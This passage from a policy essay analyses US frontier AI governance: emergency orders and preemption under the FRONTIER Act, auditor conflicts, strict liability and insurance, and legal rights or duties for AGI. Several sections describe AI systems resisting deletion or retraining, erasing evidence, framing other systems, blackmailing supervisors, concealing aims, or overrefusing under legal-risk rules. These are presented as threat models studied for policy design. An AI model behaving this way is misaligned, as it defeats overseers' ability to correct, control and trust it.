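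The deadlines could leave the Secretary only five days to issue a final order if the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the decision takes the full 30 days. A clerical delay could then put a dangerous model back in use, because the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and cannot issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. The bill also makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

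Developers also have reason to worry, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this might include any model that poses a material risk today, even if nobody expects an accident soon. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims, so a company might have to shut down its main product for up to 45 days because of a mistaken preliminary judgment.

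The maximum civil penalty for defying an order is $10 million a day for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if it depended on one model and faced a penalty for only one violation, paying would cost less than obeying. The criminal penalty is a better deterrent, since anyone who wilfully violated the order could face up to ten years in prison.

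Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by copying the banned model's abilities into a smaller one. But the order binds people and companies, so it works only if somebody can still stop the model. In California, Newsom's order of 18 September contemplates a "kill switch" verified by the government, according to Mondaq, and IVO staff stationed inside frontier companies. A working switch would make an emergency order easier to carry out, but rules would still be needed on who may use it and how a company can appeal.

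### The state laws it would displace

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from requiring AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report safety incidents. The sponsors aim this preemption at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The New York law also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and the Illinois law adds audits.

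States could still enforce general laws, such as negligence law, and regulate businesses that use AI. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, since they concern how a company treats its staff. SB 813 would probably survive because it does not require developers to do anything. However, California could no longer require frontier developers to undergo audits of how they manage catastrophic risk.

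The wording may be disputed in court. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations". California could argue that its obligations are not new because they were in force before the federal law. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but a judge would start with the text.

Preemption would also cover more developers than the federal duties that replace the state laws. It would protect anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties would begin at 10^26 training operations. If a company trained a dangerous biological model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could require it to audit or disclose the catastrophic risk. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, even larger models would be exempt from both federal duties and these state requirements.

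The June draft would have preempted a broader class of state laws, those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the rule (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, argued that fifty different sets of rules could make the United States fall behind China. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that states had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled, and called limits on them "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

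Houchin's argument is strongest where states impose conflicting technical requirements on the same model. It is weaker for reports and audits, because a company can often meet several such laws by following the strictest. The bill's slow start strengthens Carson's argument. If preemption applied on enactment, states could not enforce their own rules during the year before large developers needed a federal safety framework. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect.

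Trahan's reported rewrite would partly address the critics' objections. Federal law would displace only less stringent state laws, according to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. States could experiment with tougher rules, but courts would have to decide what "less stringent" means when, for example, a state law requires faster incident reports than the federal one but applies to fewer companies. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

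### Auditors and the companies that pay them

The FRONTIER Act lets each of the largest developers choose its own IVO. The best evidence on this kind of arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

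Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

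| Reform in Gujarat | Nearest provision of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None; the developer chooses its IVO |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | None; regulations would deal with conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding |
| Repeat measurements | The Under Secretary may order another assessment to check an IVO's findings |
| Pay tied to accuracy | Loss of licence if a verified model proves inadequately controlled |

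The researchers introduced several reforms together, so the experiment does not show how well repeat checks would work if companies still chose their auditors. AI verifiers could also depend more on each client for income than the auditors in Gujarat did. If three IVOs shared six very large developers equally, each would have only two clients, and losing one could cost it about half its income.

Any reform is also limited because an independent verification organisation (IVO), unlike a team measuring the dust from a chimney, makes some estimates that nobody can check by measuring again. An official could rerun a test of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, but no instrument could check an IVO's estimate that the model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. An IVO could therefore bias that estimate in its client's favour without falsifying any test result.

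Aircraft certification shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of its certification work. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the employees with delegated authority who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

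Supporters of private verification can fairly reply that an IVO is a separate company, whereas Boeing's certifiers worked for the manufacturer. The bill also has some safeguards against the loss of information. An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The IVO would also have to disclose any serious limits on its access. After the crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated certifiers but kept the system. Still, the Boeing case shows why the Under Secretary would need engineers who can understand a technical report and notice what is missing.

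Ball argues that specialised private verifiers would know more about AI companies than a government regulator could, and would use AI to improve their methods. He accepts that many of their experts would come from the industry and may own shares in it. His remedies include making staff sell those shares, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still need to keep AI companies as clients.

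Congress could deal with that by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs at random and pay them from fees on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, so collecting the money this way would be familiar. The change would remove much of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark hoped would improve regulation. IVOs could compete on accuracy instead, with more assignments going to those whose findings were confirmed when another team repeated the tests.

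## Liability and compulsory insurance

Ball would protect verified developers from some lawsuits. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would instead make lawsuits the main control on AI risk. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. Under his proposal, a developer would have to pay for the harm its systems caused and, in some cases, for much greater harm they could have caused.

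### Weil's design

Weil starts from externalities, the costs a company imposes on outsiders. If a developer keeps the profits from a model while strangers bear part of the risk, it has too little reason to be careful. American negligence law only partly corrects this, because a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe. A developer that followed the industry's best practice might release an agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts and still owe nothing. Courts also rarely ask whether a company should have waited another year or done more safety research, though these may be the most important precautions for AGI.

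He proposes three changes:

- Courts would apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI, as they do to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.
- If a system caused limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that condition.
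- Developers would have to buy liability insurance before training or deploying advanced systems. The required cover would rise with a system's dangerous capabilities.

Judges could adopt strict liability without a statute by treating AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the usual American test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Developers would reply that AI is in common usage because hundreds of millions of people use it. Their opponents could answer that the relevant activity is training frontier models, which only a few companies do. A legislature could settle the matter faster than a series of appeals.

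LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends a similar but more selective package: strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain applications, and lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future driverless cars.

Weil argues that people who doubt the danger should also be able to accept strict liability, because a developer whose models are safe will rarely have to pay. This is an advantage over a ban, which imposes the same burden whether or not the danger exists. But the argument assumes that courts estimate risk accurately. A safe developer could lose a great deal of money if a jury believed an expert who overstated the risk.

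### An invented example

Of Shavell's four factors, the developer's superior knowledge most clearly supports Weil's argument, and its inability to pay is the main obstacle. In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $10 billion has a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $1 million because it can pay at most $10 billion if the catastrophe happens.

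Weil's punitive damages would collect the missing $99 million from cases in which the company could still pay. As before, H is the harm and A the developer's assets. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe and m the chance of a near miss that injures somebody and leads to a successful lawsuit. The punitive damages need to be

p × (H − A) / m.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Can the developer pay? |
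|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.98 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $9.9 billion | Barely |
| 0.1% | $99 billion | No |

At 1%, the award leaves the developer only $100 million to compensate the people it actually injured. With these figures, the developer will run out of money again unless near misses are at least 99 times as likely as the catastrophe.

Some accidents reveal little about catastrophic risk, so Weil would also have courts consider how closely the victim's injury is connected to that risk. A large award makes sense if precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also have halved the chance of a catastrophe. A chatbot's false statement about a politician might justify no extra damages.

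Courts would struggle with these estimates because the award is proportional to p. If one side's expert put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other's put it at 1 in 100,000, their proposed awards would differ by a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages, holding in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not directly punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. If the near miss caused $50 million in damage, an award of $9.9 billion would be 198 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite a 1993 decision that upheld a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. A statute that described the payment as a charge for risk instead of a punishment might be more likely to be upheld, but no court has tested one.

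### When nobody is left to sue

After human extinction there would be no plaintiffs or courts. Weil replies that the prospect of paying for near misses affects developers before any disaster or near miss happens, as long as they expect that a near miss might.

The reply is strongest for systems that have many small failures before a serious one. It is much weaker for an AGI that conceals its aims until people can no longer stop it, because such a system might produce no near misses. Large awards could also encourage developers to hide near misses, so the law would need to protect whistleblowers and require developers to report near misses.

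Even if near misses were frequent, damages for them could not cover the risk of human extinction. If a court valued each of roughly 8 billion lives at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. A 1-in-10,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of $8 trillion, which no company could pay even if a near miss were certain. The insurance requirement might then act as a ban, since a developer that could not find an insurer would not be allowed to proceed. Weil accepts this result, arguing that a company should not deploy a system it cannot persuade an insurer to cover.

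### What insurers can and cannot price

In the invented example, compulsory cover of $100 billion would solve the problem in theory. Suppose the chance of a near miss is 0.1%. The developer and its insurer could together pay $110 billion after a catastrophe, so the punitive damages would need to be only $89 billion, which they could also pay. A fair premium would be $89 million, and the developer would expect to pay another $11 million from its own assets, so it would bear the full $100 million of expected harm. If the developer halved the risk and the insurer noticed, the developer's premium would fall.

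No commercial insurer sells anything close to $100 billion of liability cover to one company. California and New York forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so Weil's scheme could work there only if lawmakers made an exception.

Insurers can price losses that are common, limited in size and mostly independent of each other. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one such loss, in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million, an insurer can expect about $100 million in claims and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If instead all the customers rely on one model that has a 1% chance of failing for everyone at once, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the worst case is $10 billion and grows with each policy sold.

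Insurers have no record of past claims for an AGI catastrophe. They can model possible causes, as they do for rare earthquakes, but would have to rely heavily on expert judgement. Some have preferred to avoid AI risks altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

Supporters of compulsory insurance also hope that insurers will act as private regulators by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) finds that insurers often do little to reduce their customers' risks. An insurer that pays for safety advice may lose the customer to a competitor once the advice has lowered the customer's risk. An AI insurer would have more reason to inspect if it had billions of dollars at stake, though it would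 need some of the same scarce experts as a government agency.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power has relied on compulsory insurance since the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers were unwilling to cover the worst accidents in full, and companies did not want to build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits. The present system has several layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site.
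2. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own, in annual instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide just over $16 billion.
3. Liability ends there. Congress has undertaken to consider what further compensation is necessary, but victims have no guarantee of full payment.

For the most serious accidents, operators also give up the right to argue that they were not at fault, which makes their liability close to strict.

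The pool gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety, since one company's accident can cost all the others money. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants. Insurers paid about $70 million for that accident, far less than the limit. The system has never been tested by a disaster as large as Fukushima. The Japanese operator has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation for that disaster, roughly four times what the American pool could provide. Japan does not cap an operator's liability, but the company could not have paid without government support.

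A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. Six frontier developers would have to contribute about $2.7 billion each to raise $16 billion, which the largest could manage, but about $167 billion each to raise $1 trillion. If one developer's AGI caused a catastrophe, the other developers' value might also collapse just when victims needed their money.

Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends much of the nuclear model for frontier AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Making one company liable simplifies lawsuits and spares insurers from covering the same accident several times. The cap would make insurance easier to find but weaken the incentive to prevent larger disasters, because a developer would expect to pay no more for a $1 trillion accident than for a $16 billion one. American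 nuclear operators also need a licence from a federal regulator, so their example does not show that insurance can replace prior approval.

### Compensation funds

Strict liability and insurance may not help someone whose injury no one could have foreseen. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) points out that even strict liability commonly requires that the defendant could foresee at least the type of harm. Some machine-learning systems may fail in ways that cause unforeseeable types of harm. After years of public warnings about loss of control, a frontier developer would have trouble arguing that a rogue agent was unforeseeable, but it might argue this convincingly about a new kind of injury.

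Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect customers when a financial firm fails. A scheme would pay when a lawsuit had little chance of succeeding because the harm was unforeseeable or the case was too expensive or complex. The AI industry would supply at least part of the money. They see the schemes as a backup to ordinary liability, and they oppose a general move to strict liability because it might discourage innovation.

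A fund can pay victims within months, whereas a lawsuit may take years. How well it deters carelessness depends on who pays. If ten developers contribute equally, a company that causes $1 billion of harm pays only $100 million of it, and the other nine pay the rest even if they were careful. The US fund for vaccine injuries has this weakness because it relies on a flat tax on each dose. A levy that rose with each developer's risk would deter carelessness better, but somebody would have to measure that risk.

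In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers fees based on surveys of expert opinion. This would collect money for an extreme risk before any accident or near miss. But it would also give experts considerable power over an industry in which many of them work, and the government might have trouble raising enough to cover a disaster it had promised to pay for.

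### Tracing the harm to a company

Even under strict liability, the victim has to show which system caused the harm and who was responsible for it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user, who asked for something lawful, and the developer, who sold a general-purpose tool, can each blame the copying on a decision that no person made, and nobody can sue the agents because they are not legal persons.

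They propose using the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine what goal the system pursued, what consequences it could predict and what safeguards it had, then work out how each company or user contributed. This might help divide responsibility, but it depends on good records of what the agent did. Joint and several liability would make this division less urgent for the victim.

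According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a leading statement of American agency law already treats a program as its user's instrument, so a business cannot blame its software as if it were an independent wrongdoer. Developers can still shift the cost by contract. One large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term does not bind a stranger whom the agent injures, but it may help the developer recover the damages from its customer, who knows much less about the model. A liability statute meant to make developers careful would have to restrict these terms.

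### Omohundro's objection and provable contracts

In *Regulating AGI*, Steve Omohundro accepts that liability law, despite its faults, can work for today's AI, but argues that AGI will make it useless. An AGI could break into the computers that record its actions, erase the evidence, hide where it came from or make another system look guilty. People can also download a model and modify it anonymously on ordinary hardware. If investigators cannot identify the model, they will not know which company should pay.

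His objection also applies to punitive damages. In the invented example, an award of $9.9 billion is enough if every near miss leads to a successful lawsuit. If investigators can trace only one near miss in 20, the award must be $198 billion.

Omohundro's more modest remedy is a provenance record for every model and its outputs, showing who created the model and how others changed it. Some cameras already sign their pictures cryptographically so that people can detect alterations. Cloud companies could similarly sign records of models on their servers, and websites or drone makers could refuse models without a valid record. These records would make lawsuits easier, but only over systems that depended on services with these checks.

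He would prefer to prevent the harm with provable contracts, which he and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2023. They work as follows:

1. People write a rule in a precise mathematical language.
2. The AGI proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the rule.
3. A small, secure program checks the proof. Finding a proof may be very difficult, but checking one is easy; a checker for one mathematical language takes only 708 lines of code.
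4. The machine or network carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

A bank could use this method to limit an agent's payments to $10,000 each and to accounts on an approved list. The bank would not have to trust the agent or know who built it, since a false proof would fail the check. Omohundro considers human supervisors a poor substitute because they are too slow and an AGI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them.

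The method is much harder to apply to the dangers that matter most. "Do not help anyone make a biological weapon" has not yet been expressed mathematically, and a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model it uses. Omohundro admits that turning human knowledge into precise safety rules will take enormous effort, though he expects AI to do much of the work. Every important machine would also need a gate, including those in countries that do not require one. A government would have to order companies to install the gates and check that they did, so provable contracts would not remove the need for a regulator. Banks, laboratories and power companies could still use such contracts for narrow rules before AGI arrives.

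### The two liability bills

The Trump administration favours liability, mostly under existing law, over new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think this would work better than new regulation. Legal experts told her that current law might be too weak. There are few precedents on who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be.

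Hacking is a clear example of the problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets a victim who loses at least $5,000 sue, but it generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, as Dickinson Wright explains. A company may not know that its agent is breaking into someone else's computers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) reported that day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they had introduced the bill. It had not become law by December.

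MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer that committed or attempted a hacking offence.

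The bill is therefore much narrower than Weil's design. Prosecutors and victims would still have to prove fault, and the bill covers hacking but not, for example, an agent that helps someone make a pathogen. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley emphasised reckless design, but "reason to know" is easier to prove. A developer that has tested its model's hacking skills could hardly claim ignorance, so most cases against frontier developers would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A company that ran its own unreleased agent might also count as the operator, in which case the bill would cover some internal use.

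Hawley also sponsors a broader liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Senator Dick Durbin. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Targeted News Service calls a discussion draft. It aims to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents and to make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Crowell & Moring, both the CLAIM Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill would create claims over hacking incidents.

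Third parties need legal protection most. A hospital that buys an AI agent can negotiate a warranty or choose another supplier, but a hospital attacked by someone else's agent has no contract with the developer and may not know who the developer is. A right to sue would be of little use to the attacked hospital unless it could also obtain the developer's logs.

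## Legal rights and duties for the AI systems themselves

A liability suit needs a person or organisation as defendant, so if an AGI escaped from its developer or outlasted it, the victim might have nobody to sue. Two designs would therefore apply the law to the AI system as well as to its maker. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose letting AGIs make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose legal duties for AI agents, and want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law.

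No country has adopted either design. Idaho and Utah have gone the other way and barred legal personhood for AI.

### A game in which both sides attack

Under current law an AI system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will. Suppose an AGI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The owner has a strong reason to replace the AGI, and the AGI has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is deleted. Since the police and courts would side with the owner, the AGI might treat people in general as a threat.

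Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and an AGI, in which each side can "attack" the other or "ignore" it, meaning leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AGI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AGI, it means doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AGI attacks | 1,000 each | AGI 5,000, humans 0 |
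| AGI ignores | AGI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AGI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AGI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had ignored the other.

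The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order assumes that the winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that striking first is better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be a different game, such as one where each side prefers peace if it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

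In this game, a law that only threatens to punish the AGI achieves nothing, because the AGI already expects humans to delete it if they can, and a fine or prison sentence cannot make its prospects worse.

### How trade changes the game

An AGI and its owner could promise not to destroy each other, but no court would be left to enforce the promise after a serious breach. Courts can enforce smaller bargains. An AGI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Salib and Goldstein argue that such bargains could keep the peace, in these steps:

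1. Without enforceable contracts, a party that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Both expect to be cheated, so neither performs, and each gets 1.
2. If courts award damages, cheating brings only 2. Both parties do better by performing, which gives each of them 3.
3. Both parties survive a trade and can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game.
4. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

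An AGI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue over deliberate damage, or people could force it into bargains by threatening to damage it.

The figure of 1,667 ignores the possibility that trade might end. Salib and Goldstein suggest that allowing for a lower value on future gains would generally just mean more rounds, but this is only true up to a point. If the AGI values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth

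3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AGI that saw more than about a 20% chance each year of trade ending would do better to attack. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3%.

The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost all its earlier earnings. An AGI that had already earned 4,998 would therefore gain only 2 by attacking. A real AGI would probably keep its earnings and might take the humans' earnings too. Its past trades would then do nothing to restrain it, so to deter an attack, future trade would have to be worth more than attacking at every moment.

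Even when trade is worth more, the AGI will attack if it is sufficiently sure that humans are about to. Let V be the value of long-run trade to the AGI and q the chance it gives to a human attack. Trade is the better choice when

(1 − q) × V > q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 5,000.

If V is 10,000, the AGI should trade as long as q is below 83%, but if V is only 6,000, the limit falls to 50%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still take an AI's work by force, because giving up that advantage would show that they meant to cooperate. Legislators, however, would have to give it up when they saw the least need to.

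Research on people gives the argument some support. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people had similar needs and roughly similar abilities, and unlike AI systems, they could not copy themselves in large numbers.

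### Why some other rights would not help

A right not to be deleted might reassure an AGI. Humans could still make it work for them, but would have to treat it better. In the model, an AGI that obeys under this arrangement gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Both sides prefer this to their alternatives, since the AGI would get 1,000 from a war and humans would get 3,000 by leaving the AGI alone.

This peace depends on the payoffs chosen. If a successful attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the two sides have only 3,999 to divide when the AGI obeys. The AGI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so no division gives both sides enough.

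The right is also hard to trust, because it burdens humans and brings them little in return. A government that expected AGIs to become stronger might revoke it and attack while it still could. Contracts are more credible because humans would lose their own gains from trade if they stopped honouring them.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because an AGI could use privacy to hide new abilities and its copies could soon outnumber people. They take no firm position on political rights in the published article, though an earlier summary of their argument, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), described these as probably superfluous. Without a vote, AGIs might fear that a government would tax away their property. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies cannot vote either, and governments want their business, so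 they rarely tax them to destruction. But a foreign company usually has a home government to defend it, and an AGI might not.

### What the model assumes about AGI

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that discusses the model, says there is almost no other formal work on strategic conflict between humans and AGI. The model has therefore had little testing against competing models, and its conclusions depend heavily on four assumptions.

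- The AGI pursues goals that partly conflict with human ones, and it responds rationally to incentives. It need not be conscious. But trade could not pacify a system whose main goal was to harm people.
- Humans act as one player and AIs as another. In reality, a company might honour its AGI's contracts while a foreign army tried to destroy the same system.
- The AGI has moderate power, enough to have some chance of winning a war but not enough to win one cheaply.
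- Human labour remains valuable to the AGI after the two sides have exchanged whatever other resources they want to trade.

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to defend the last assumption, which may seem the least plausible because an AGI could eventually do every job better than a person. Under this principle, a party gains by buying work that would distract it from something more valuable. They imagine an AGI that only wants to discover prime numbers and is short of chips. Suppose maintaining its own servers for an hour would use chips that could otherwise find primes worth $1,000 to it. If a person charged $300 an hour and took two hours, the AGI would still save $400 by hiring that person.

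The argument fails if the AGI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, because it would then have a reason to take the power supply for itself. Comparative advantage also shows only that some exchange would benefit both sides. The AGI might still pay people too little to cover food and shelter, particularly if its activities made land or electricity expensive.

The most serious objection is that rights could make an AGI more dangerous by letting it earn money and buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that the effect of rights depends on how powerful the AI is. A weak AI remains controllable with or without rights, and an overwhelmingly powerful one can defeat humanity either way. An AI of moderate power would attack if it had no rights, they argue, so granting it rights at least delays the conflict. They concede that the delay could be harmful if the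 AGI used the time to become overwhelmingly powerful.

This reply relies on sorting AIs correctly. If a little money would turn a controllable system into a serious threat, the system would probably count as moderate from the start under its definitions. A legislator would have to recognise such a system before granting it rights, and might mistake it for a weak one. The claim that a moderate AI would attack anyway also comes from modelling the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If the real game is less hostile, humans might have been able to contain the system with acceptable losses, and granting it rights would remove that chance.

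AGIs would lose their rights if they used their wealth to become more threatening. They could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They might also have to report how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could further discourage an attack with an emergency system that could cripple advanced chip production. This system would need protection against accidents, false alarms and sabotage.

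### Building agents that obey the law

Law-following AI is meant to avoid the need for such bargaining. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to serve their users loyally but only within the law. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for the people they serve. They are most concerned with high-stakes settings such as government, where they say agents should comply with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Today, a leader who wants to do something illegal needs help from officials, some of whom may refuse, but obedient AI agents in those roles would carry out the orders.

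Salib and Goldstein distinguish their approach from that of O'Keefe and colleagues, who would train an AI to be motivated to obey the law. Under Salib and Goldstein's approach, an AGI with legal rights would obey because it could lose money or freedom if it didn't.

#### Duties without full personhood

An AI can have legal duties without having all the legal rights of a human. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) draws on the legal theorist Visa Kurki's view that personhood is a bundle of separate rights, duties and capacities. Companies, for example, can own property but cannot vote in elections. A statute could require an AI agent not to hack computers without giving it any right to own property or sue. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent a "legal actor".

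A legal duty on AI agents would make "obey the law" a meaningful instruction for them. Most criminal laws apply to persons, so an agent that breaks into a bank's computers on its own initiative may commit no crime. If the law imposed the same duty on the agent as on a person, its developer would have a standard to train it against, and a court could decide whether the agent had met it.

Many crimes also require intent or knowledge, and nobody can be sure that an AI has mental states like a person's. A legislature could define an AI agent's intent and knowledge by what it did and what information it used. If an agent's working notes recorded that a house had flooded twice, but the agent told a buyer that it had never flooded, a court could treat the statement as a knowing lie. This test would work less well if the notes did not accurately reflect how the agent reached its decision.

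#### When the law is unclear

Earlier scholars often imagined that programmers would translate laws into computer code, which is practical only for simple rules. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language. An agent could therefore handle an unclear law somewhat as a careful lawyer does, by predicting how a court would rule.

The agent would still need a rule about how much legal risk to accept. If it refused every action with more than a 5% chance of being illegal, it might refuse a lot of legitimate work in fields such as copyright, where lawyers often disagree. If it accepted any action that was probably legal, it might take a 49% chance of committing a serious crime. Under a sensible rule, it would accept less legal risk as the possible harm increased. It could also look for a clearly lawful way to do the task or ask a human lawyer.

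Somebody has to choose the threshold and decide whose law applies when, for example, an agent serves a French customer from a data centre in Texas while sending messages to people in Brazil. Governments also pass oppressive laws, and an agent that obeyed all of them might help a dictatorship find its critics. Limiting the duties to a core of constitutional and criminal law reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a dictatorship can also write the criminal law.

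#### Conditions on use

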